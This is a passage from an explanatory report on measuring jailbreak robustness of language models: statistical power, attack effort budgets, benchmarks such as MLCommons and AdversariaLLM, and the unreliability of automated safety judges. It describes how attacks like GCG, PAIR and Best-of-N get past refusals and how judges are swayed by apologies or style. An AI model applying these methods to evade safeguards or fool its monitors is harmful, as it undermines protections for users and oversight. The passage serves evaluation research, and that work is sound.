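Even with identical set-ups, two laboratories can report different success rates because each tests only a sample of possible harmful requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The measured rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. A second laboratory using 150 different prompts from the same source could easily get 45% or 56%.

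Comparing two systems takes more prompts than many people expect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of prompts $n$ needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two rates:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$ (80% power). The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much results vary from prompt to prompt, and it depends on the design of the comparison.

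Take two systems with true attack success rates of 50% and 55%. If each answers its own set of prompts, the variances of the two add up:

$$\sigma^2=0.50\times0.50+0.55\times0.45=0.4975$$

With $\delta=0.05$, this gives about 1,560 prompts per system. If both systems answer the same prompts, the researcher can subtract one result from the other on each prompt. The difference is zero wherever the systems agree, so only the disagreements contribute. If the systems disagree on a share $d$ of the prompts, then

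$$\sigma^2=d-\delta^2$$

Suppose $d$ is 15% because the attack succeeds on only the second system for 10% of prompts and on only the first for 5%. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.1475 and the formula gives 463 prompts. A slightly more cautious version gives 469, so about 470 prompts are enough, less than a third as many as before.

This reduction depends on the disagreement rate $d$. At 30% disagreement, the comparison needs about 930 prompts. If the two systems' results were unrelated, they would disagree on half the prompts, and the comparison would again need 1,560. Average scores barely constrain $d$, because success rates of 50% and 55% are compatible with anything from 5% to 95% disagreement. Only per-item outputs show which prompts each attack succeeded on. If a laboratory publishes them, others can make the comparison with fewer prompts and without rerunning its model.

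The same formula shows what the usual prompt sets can detect when success rates are near 50%:

| Number of prompts | Smallest detectable difference, separate prompts | Same prompts, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 1,560 | 5 points | 3 points |

The usual significance test for paired results is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for comparing classifiers. It uses only the items on which the two models disagree and tests whether those disagreements favor one model more than chance would explain.

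Missing per-item outputs left one comparison examined by Beyer and colleagues unresolved. A paper on OpenAI's o1 compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues had to measure pixels in a figure to estimate that o1 had answered 232 requests and Claude 222, and an unpaired test found no significant difference ($p\approx0.12$). But both models were given the same requests, so a paired test could be used if the per-item outputs were available. It would find the difference significant if the models disagreed on only 20 requests, 15 in o1's favour and 5 in Claude's, but not if they disagreed on 40. The figure does not show how many they disagreed on. The o1 paper also drew on larger internal datasets, and Beyer and colleagues consider its overall findings sound.

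Kotawala tested pairing on 40 real comparisons from a public leaderboard for general abilities. The paired formula needed fewer questions than the unpaired one in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect the observed difference with 80% power. In one of them, two models differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions. That test is too small to separate the two models reliably, which doesn't prove that they are equally good. Jailbreak tests with a few hundred prompts can detect only much larger gaps.

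Kotawala also warns against correcting for pairing by multiplying the output of a calculator designed for separate samples by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. This common shortcut gives about half the required sample size with three of the five tools and formulas tested (515 instead of 1,028 in one example).

Adding near-copies of existing prompts reduces the standard error less than these formulas predict, because the formulas assume that prompts are independent. HarmfulQA, a set of 1,920 requests, includes 20 that differ only in the harmful goal at the end. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating standard errors by group when questions are related. On a reading test with several questions per passage, this tripled the standard error.

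Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt sets speed up research and are sufficient when effects are large. For example, 100 prompts were enough to show that the system message mattered. Small sets are much less suitable for deciding which of two similar defences is better, as many papers try to do.

### Why researchers have to record effort

RobustBench limits pixel changes so that the correct label stays the same, but text has no equivalent limit. Users can type whatever they like, so a realistic test has to allow almost any prompt. Limiting the number of changed words would not help either, because someone can rewrite a request completely without changing its meaning, while replacing "balloon" with "person" turns a harmless question into a violent one.

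Without a limit on the prompt, the obvious thing to hold constant is the effort that goes into finding one. Otherwise a method can look better simply because it had more tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Even with $p$ at 1%, this reaches 98% after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The new method had produced 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG had produced a single answer from its final prompt. Both figures are called attack success rates, but they measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more effective.

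Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by putting Chu's 160 requests to a Llama-2 model 50 times each, without any attack, at a setting that makes answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu's study scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests were harmless to begin with. They still suggest that a study which allows 50 tries should report the success rate of 50 plain repetitions. More tries also give an automated judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

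Researchers can measure an attack's effort in several ways, which can rank attacks differently. By Beyer and colleagues' rough count, GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 passes through the model per prompt and one complete answer. Another attack, PAIR, needs up to 60 complete answers from the model under test and as many from a second model, or about 60,000 passes in total. PAIR therefore uses less computation but needs more complete answers. Running time depends on the hardware, and outsiders usually cannot calculate the computation used by a hosted model. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same level of effort or the same success rate, and showing how success grows with effort. GCG, for instance, looks more efficient when researchers stop it early, because it reaches much of its success in far fewer steps than usual.

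Recent public rankings also measure effort differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to break a model's safeguards reliably. Two of the four leading models it tested in July 2026 broke for less than $300 each, and the other two held. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance of a break within one attempt, which was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in a November 2026 test of safeguards against chemical misuse. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing what an attempt costs and how quickly the chance of a break rises with repeated attempts.

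Researchers who agree on a budget can still choose different settings for the attack itself. Many attacks have numerous variants, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across them. HarmBench standardised the prompts and the judge but not the choice of attack variant.

### AdversariaLLM

Shared software can remove some of these differences. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox of the same name from Beyer's group at the Technical University of Munich. It includes 12 attacks and several sets of harmful and harmless requests, and a companion package provides 13 judges. The toolbox also corrects faulty chat templates for the models it supports and requires users to specify the numerical precision.

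The toolbox also checks more strictly for prompts that no typed message could produce, which can arise when an attack works directly on tokens. Success with such a prompt does not show what a user could do, so it is invalid in the same way as success with an image that exceeds the allowed change. In 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox rejected 56.4% of the candidate prompts, compared with 54.7% for an existing filter. The difference is small on average but affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed earlier filters could not have been typed.

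Correcting how tokens were handled raised attack success by up to 28 percentage points, with the same model weights, prompts and attack. The 28-point increase was for GCG on Llama-2 and matches the gap between 63% and 91% described above, so it is probably the same effect and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The toolbox also corrects how answers are generated. Researchers usually run several prompts through a model together to save time. If the prompts differ in length, common software can produce different answers than it would when running each prompt alone, even if the model always picks the most likely next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the toolbox's answers matched the one-at-a-time reference over 256 tokens in 71% of cases, compared with 19% for the standard code.

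The gain varies by model. In a test of six models, answers stayed identical to the reference for an average of 56 tokens instead of 22, but for Phi-3-mini the match became shorter. These averages are hard to reconcile with the 71% figure. If 71% of Llama-3.1's answers had matched for all 256 tokens, its average would be at least 180, but in this test it was 53. The two results presumably come from different experiments. Answers that are worded differently can also still receive the same verdict, which may be why Chao and colleagues saw so little difference between local and cloud runs.

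For each attack, the toolbox records the number of queries, the time and the computation used. It separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of collecting answers, so readers can see the trade-off between GCG and PAIR. It also saves the exact tokens the model received at every step. This helps with problems such as templates that insert the current date, so that the same code sends a slightly different prompt each day.

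The toolbox's paper lists several limits. Results may still vary slightly across hardware. Many of the attacks need access to the model's weights, so the toolbox focuses on open models. It does not yet directly support defences added around a model rather than built into it. It is uncertain whether other researchers will adopt it, because earlier toolboxes saw limited use. Beyer and colleagues report that people often prefer to write their own code, since shared frameworks can be inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn.

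### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

Users of a toolbox choose their own prompts, models and attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, tries to set these in advance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) gives the rules and first results.

| Choice | Rule in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Systems | Open-weight chat models in order of recent downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes |
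| Requests | 24 for each of 11 types of harm, 264 in total |
| Attacks | Only known ones, at least one from each of eight categories |
| Attack settings | Those that work best on about 15 separate development prompts |
| Generation | A single exchange, with the same settings for the plain and the attacked version of a request |
| Scoring | One written standard and one fixed group of automated judges |

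To choose requests, Maple and colleagues put about 12,000 existing prompts to 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. For each type of harm, they then selected the 75 prompts that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of them. The chosen requests are demonstrably hazardous, but most models refuse them, so an attack has refusals to overcome. Because the requests are not a random sample, a model's score on them does not estimate how often it misbehaves in general.

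The design's most useful feature is that each system answers every request both with and without an attack. The main result, the resilience gap, is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack. Measuring the difference deals with the problem in Chu's prompt set, where up to half the plain requests already counted as successes. Across eight systems and eleven attacks, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The results leave out a twelfth attack because the judges could not score it properly. The judges make enough mistakes on the other eleven that Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

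The average gap of 7.57 points depends heavily on which models are included. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average of roughly −0.5 for the five larger ones if every model counts equally. The plan was to test five of each, but two of the ten selected models became unavailable on the cloud service. With five of each and the same class averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

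A negative gap means a system gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one, as three of the larger models did. These models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the disguised requests, or the judges may have misread their answers. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Sampling error makes the results for individual types of harm imprecise. For each type, the baseline consists of 192 answers, 24 from each of the eight systems. The 1.56% for violent crimes is therefore three unsafe answers. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under attack, which may well be chance. The baseline would have a standard error of about 2.9 points even if all 192 answers were independent, and they are not, because they respond to only 24 different requests. Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results by type of harm, partly because they could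 not yet give proper margins of error.

Results are comparable only while the rules stay the same. In 2025, the gap for text models in version 0.5 was 19.8 points, though MLCommons did not name the systems tested. Because the systems, requests, attacks and judges all changed between the two versions, the drop to 7.57 points is not evidence that models have become safer.

Maple and colleagues also report breaking one of their own rules. Models that help create the attacks are not supposed to be tested, but one attack used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B that was also among the eight systems. The team noticed only after running the tests and kept the results. They warn that this model's gap may be too large, but calculate that removing the attack would not change its grade.

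Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the success rates in the original papers for some of the attacks. They suggest that definitions of success range from the absence of an explicit refusal to an answer that fulfils the harmful request, and that newer models may resist older attacks. Other researchers can't examine these discrepancies because MLCommons gives only authorised reviewers access to the attack prompts and code. Outsiders can compare the eight systems with one another, but they cannot rerun the benchmark or add another system.

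## Automated judges: scores that repeat but may be wrong

MLCommons scores every answer with one fixed group of judges, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench each supply a standard judge. Two laboratories that run the same judge on the same answers should report nearly the same attack success rate, so the rate is reproducible. It is valid only if the answers counted as successes are harmful, and repeating the measurement cannot establish that. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones will tend to repeat the mistake in every laboratory that uses it.

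Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used 21 language models to judge which of two answers was better, and found that some were consistent but favoured answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for consistency when they judged the same pairs again. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose its favoured position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%.

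### How a judge works and how researchers check it

A judge receives the harmful request, the model's answer and instructions on what counts as harmful. Many judges reply "yes" or "no". Others give a score, and the researcher picks a cutoff, which can greatly change the measured success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), one judge scored answers from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

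Some judges are ordinary chat models with a grading prompt, and others are classifiers trained for the task. Mazeika and colleagues trained HarmBench's classifier to imitate GPT-4's verdicts over 15 rounds, each time adding the answers on which the two disagreed to the training data.

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. Precision is the share of the judge's harmful verdicts that people agree with. Recall is the share of answers labelled harmful by people that the judge also marks harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measures both for four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the success rate each judge would report for these answers.

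| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a grading prompt | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a grading prompt | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a grading prompt | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |
| Majority of human annotators | – | – | 45% |

The three prompted judges are small models, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so better judges are certainly possible. When Chao and colleagues tested candidate judges for JailbreakBench on 300 labelled examples, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with the annotators more than 90% of the time. HarmBench's classifier agreed with them on only 78% of those examples, compared with 90% on its own validation set.

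Agreement can also be high because most answers are easy to judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* covers 1,040 answers from two Llama models under the GCG attack. People judged 48 of them harmful. A program that called every answer harmless would be right 95% of the time but miss every successful attack. OpenAI's moderation tool was right less often, missing 35 of the 48 harmful answers and wrongly flagging 45 others. The attack success rate based on its labels, 5.6%, is still close to the 4.6% based on human judgments, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

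### The coin-flip audit

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, suspected that judges would do worse on the strange text that attacks often produce than on the answers used to validate the judges. They took 100 random requests from HarmBench and used AdversariaLLM to run five methods on four open models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. Direct prompting, GCG and PAIR did not use a judge's verdicts to choose their answers. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, uses a judge's score to guide its search. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and selects the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

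The StrongREJECT judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and only answers above 0.5 went to human annotators. The team labelled 2,370 of these, and annotators hired through Labelbox labelled 4,272. The total is 6,642, although one passage of the paper gives 6,442. The annotators used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. When the team reviewed 90 of the Labelbox annotators' assignments, it agreed with 95% of their verdicts.

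By this standard, 1,437 answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that the number of answers falls from level 1 to level 5.

Four other judges then scored the answers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's classifier. To compare them, the team drew a subset of 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of attack and model, so that random guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges averaged 57% accuracy according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

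Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Changing the score cutoff for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, where guessing gives 50%.

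Accuracy also varied by topic. On the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy was 70%. On the other 59, weighting every request equally, it was between 41% and 48%, worse than guessing. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right.

### Is it really a coin flip?

Schwinn and colleagues' conclusion that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations is too broad, because their sample excludes every answer that StrongREJECT marked harmless. Most of those were probably plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If an attack produces 1,000 answers, and a judge is right about all 900 plain refusals but only 55% of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The audit is therefore compatible with the high agreement in earlier validation studies. *GuidedBench*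 (2025), for instance, sampled 700 answers at random, and its three judges agreed with two human experts on 89% to 97% of them. The experts agreed with each other on 93%.

The filter also made the test unusually hard for the other judges. StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated every harmless answer in the sample as harmful, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. When three of the four tested judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too.

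This objection does not affect the finding about StrongREJECT's precision. Estimating precision requires only the answers that a judge marked harmful, and people agreed with StrongREJECT on 22% of those. The low figure is not due to strict labelling, because the annotators counted partial compliance and even instructions that would not work as harmful. A stricter standard would have lowered it further. Another mixture of attacks and models would give a different percentage, but any success rate based on StrongREJECT counts false positives like these as successes.

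*What Counts as Attack Success?* supports a narrower version of the audit's conclusion with a sample that includes rejected answers. Its eight evaluators all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 harmful answers were among the 112 on which they split. A judge can therefore reach high accuracy largely from the easy answers and still get the attack success rate wrong, because that rate depends largely on the difficult ones.

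The audit cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, and for some judges missed harm is the larger problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a group of three evaluators on 600 labelled answers, including ones the evaluators had marked safe. The group agreed with people 89.0% of the time and wrongly flagged less than 5% of harmless answers from any model, but it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology.

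### Correcting a success rate

Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge counts 60 successes in 100 requests and its precision is 0.5, about 30 of them are real.

This correction can change the order of the attacks when precision differs between them; if precision were the same for all, every rate would shrink in proportion. Suppose a second attack has 45 judged successes at a precision of 0.9. About 40 of those are real, so the second attack is better, although it looked worse. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The number of attempts helps explain why. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an attack that collects 1,000 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of being wrongly credited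 with a success.

The correction is rough because it treats each judged success as resting on a single flagged answer. If a judge has flagged five answers to the same request, each with an independent 50% chance of being harmful, there is a 97% chance that at least one is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues therefore suggest collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake on that request.

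Multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision also does not account for the harmful answers the judge misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For the second system, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. Correcting for precision gives 38% and 45%, which still differ and are both below the true rate of 50%.

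Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening that accounts for both kinds of error:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. For the first system, the calculation is $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$, and the result for the second is also 0.5.

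Recall and the false positive rate are also easier to reuse than precision, which changes with how often an attack really works. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% when half the answers are harmful, but only 27% when 2% are. Precision measured on a strong attack would therefore be far too high as an estimate of the judge's precision on a weak one.

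Even so, error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that a judge assessed one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong one. Researchers may therefore need separate labelled answers for each combination of model and attack. Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labelled answers in one typical case. At that rate, testing four models against five attacks would require 4,000 labelled answers.

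### How wording sways a judge

An apology at the start of an answer usually signals a refusal, so a judge can learn to associate apologies with safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), a study from the AI company Cohere, tested 11 models as judges on 2,303 pairs of answers. In one test, each judge compared an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time, by a net margin of 97 points. Command R preferred the version without it by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected.

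The effects were smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29. Differences that large could change which model looks safer. The judges agreed with human annotators 62% to 71% of the time, but the judges that agreed more often were not consistently less affected by these changes.

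These were models from 2024 or earlier, and they compared pairs of answers, whereas a jailbreak judge usually marks one answer at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in safety judges that mark single answers. Changing only the style of the answers raised a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by as much as 24 percentage points.

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a jury of three models, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The jury was less easily swayed than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. Asking the same judge several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

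### Remedies and their costs

Schwinn and colleagues released the 41 requests that were easiest to judge as a test set called ReliableBench. Judges still misjudge about 30% of the answers, and the true error rate is probably higher because the team chose the requests using the same answers it used to measure accuracy. Dropping 59 of 100 requests also makes comparisons less precise. With separate prompts and success rates near 50%, a test of 41 requests can reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. The set may also leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, which people most need a good judge to find.

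Stress tests are meant to find a judge's weaknesses before anyone relies on its scores. JudgeStressTest, also from the audit, contains 971 answers chosen because at most one of the four judges assessed them correctly. Those judges therefore average 25% or less on it, and a new judge's score on it does not estimate its ordinary error rate. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, built the *Judge Reliability Harness*, a program that creates such tests for any judge. It rewords answers while keeping their meaning, to check whether the verdict stays the same, and alters their meaning to check whether the verdict changes. None of the four judges they tried was reliable in every setting. Such tests take extra computing time, and someone has to check that the reworded answers keep their meaning.

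Keeping one version of a judge makes results comparable from year to year, and replacing it often brings little benefit. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests of upgrades to the next larger or newer judge in a series. Only two showed a clear improvement, both for the upgrade from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up.

Developers can tune attacks or defences to exploit a fixed judge's mistakes. For this reason, JailbreakBench bars submissions from using its judge. New models may also write in ways that an old judge handles badly. A benchmark can report scores from both an old judge and a new one, but this requires the original answers and enough new human labels to tell which judge is right when they disagree.

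## What happens when published evaluations are rerun

People who rerun published evaluations mean different things by "failure". Some mean that the old code would not start, and others mean that it ran but gave a different score. The cause may be an outdated library, a flaw in the original work or a mistake in the rerun, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted.

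### Image defences that would not run

For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed working copies of many published defences against adversarial examples. From 1,652 papers that might describe such a defence, they identified 211 distinct defences with public code. They spent a few hours trying to run each one and got 46 working.

The number of papers fell from 1,652 to 211 because some were not about defences, others linked to no code, and the team left out near-duplicates, such as the many variants of adversarial training that look the same to an attacker. These exclusions are not failures, so the relevant rate is 46 out of 211, or about 22%. The rate might be different for a random sample of defences, since the team chose these for variety.

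Most failures came from old libraries or from missing instructions for installing the code or training a new model. Carlini and colleagues state that they are not calling the papers incorrect, and that in many cases they could not set up a suitable software environment. The 22% is therefore the share of code that starts within a few hours, and does not measure how many of the published robust accuracies were right. Where only the training instructions were missing, a released checkpoint would have been enough.

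Old research code causes similar problems elsewhere. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study of the Harvard Dataverse archive in which only 25% of files written in the statistics language R ran at the first attempt. It also cites another study in which over 90% of published notebooks did not document the outside packages they needed.

However, code that won't run is weak evidence against a finding. In work published in 2019, Raff reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without using the original code. That rate can't be compared directly with the 22%, because Raff worked on different papers and spent much more time. But it does show that replication often succeeds when people are willing to write the program from scratch.

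### Rerunning HELM item by item

HELM is an evaluation harness from Stanford whose maintainers publish per-item outputs as well as average scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) used these outputs to check a rerun item by item. The rerun covered three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks, which gave 42 comparisons between official and local results. The team converted both sets of results to a common record format, matched items by content, and counted how often the two scores for an item were equal.

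The items could be matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from product listings in two online shops. The official and local runs each had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions were the same.

The cause was a change in row order. HELM's program combines the listings into one table and uses a fixed random seed to choose 1,000 rows by position, such as the 12th and the 40th. A newer version of pandas, a common library for handling tables, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed selected different products. When the team went back to the library versions used in the original run, it got the official questions again. Anyone who had compared only the average scores, or matched items by ID number, would have thought both runs used the same test.

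In another case, the original run was at fault. Pythia's official answers on a synthetic reasoning benchmark were empty and scored zero, while the local answers earned low scores above zero. Under HELM's instructions, the program cut off each answer at the first line break. In the official run, the cloud service returned text that began with a line break, so the program discarded all of it. The local run served the model with different software and did not have this problem.

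On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, official and local scores agreed for about 92% of the pairs compared. HELM's settings for this benchmark make the model choose its words partly at random, so some disagreement is expected. If a model has probability $p$ of getting an item right in any one run, two independent runs agree on that item with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

because they can both be right or both be wrong. With $p$ at 4% for every item, the runs would agree 92.3% of the time. But if the model always got 4% of the items right and always got the rest wrong, they would agree every time, although the average score would be the same. In general, average agreement is

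$$\bar p^{\,2}+(1-\bar p)^2+2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over the items and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ measures how much the items differ in difficulty. An agreement of 92% is therefore compatible with chance alone, though it doesn't prove that nothing else changed. In fact something else had. The settings called for five answers per question, but the official records contain only one, so the official score for five tries was really a score for one.

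Some smaller discrepancies remain, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the model-serving software is the cause but cannot rule out differences in the checkpoint, numerical precision or tokenization.

Comparing results one by one is also useful when a study covers many methods. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented 30 published jailbreak attacks. The mean difference from the published success rates was only +0.26 percentage points because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but the mean absolute difference was 5.7 points.

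### One model, two MMLU scores

In 2023, visitors to a public ranking of open language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had scored 48.8% on MMLU, far below the result in Meta's paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found three programs in use for the same test. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with HELM, 63.6% with the code from MMLU's creators, and 48.8% with the program the leaderboard used, the Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI.

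The three programs worded the prompt slightly differently, but they also had different ways of reading the model's answer. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model's most likely next word is "Both", followed by "B":

- **The original code** compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. B is the most likely of the four, so the model gets the point.
- **HELM** looks at what the model would actually write. It would write "Both", so it gets no point.
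- **The Harness** compared the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter and all the text after it. The result then depends on how likely the model finds each full sentence, and another option may win.

| Model | HELM | Original code | Harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
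| Falcon 7B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B ranks third among these models in the first two columns and first in the last column. The Harness lowered the scores of the strong models but raised those of the weak ones, which otherwise scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Therefore, no single correction could convert one program's scores into another's.

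Anyone could rerun each program and reproduce its score, but scores from different programs were not comparable. Volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-evaluating the whole leaderboard. Since then, a description of an MMLU score from the Harness has been incomplete without the Harness version.

### Twenty-six configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) studied such choices systematically. Twelve open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks in 26 configurations. In 24 of these, which combined four layouts of the question with six orders of the options, the model wrote its answer. In the other two, the program selected the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. The weights and questions stayed the same, and the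 models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% across configurations. It ranked first in 16 of them, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-14B ranked first in eight. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to move first place from Gemma to Qwen, whatever the order of the options. The leads were large, with a median of about 180 questions when Gemma ranked first and 100 when Qwen did.

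Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B also ranked first in one probability-based configuration each, Llama by only one question and Mixtral by three. Some researchers consider this kind of scoring unsuitable for chat models, and excluding it reduces the number of models that ranked first from four to two. Mixtral's first place is still striking because it ranked 11th of 12 in Parupudi's reference configuration.

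Parupudi also argues that the ranking of neighbouring models depends on unstable questions. A question counts as stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Each pair of neighbouring models had between 72 and 336 questions that were stable for both. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results on all of these questions, and four more differed on only one.

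This evidence is weaker than it seems because the definition of stability is so strict. If one model answers a question correctly in 25 configurations and its neighbour in only two, the question clearly favours the first model, but the analysis excludes it as unstable for both. Two models can differ on a stable question only if one is always right and the other always wrong, which should be rare for models of similar ability. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally good. The changes of winner are firmer evidence because they depend only on the scores.

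Part of the wide range may also reflect trouble with formats rather than gaps in knowledge, because the study does not separate wrong answers from answers that the program could not read. On one of the four benchmarks, the correct option was always listed first in the reference configuration. Excluding that benchmark reduces the number of models that can rank first from four to three. The study covers only multiple-choice tests, but the effects of chat templates on attack success described earlier suggest that other kinds of evaluation are also sensitive to configuration choices.

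### A ranking that failed its own audit

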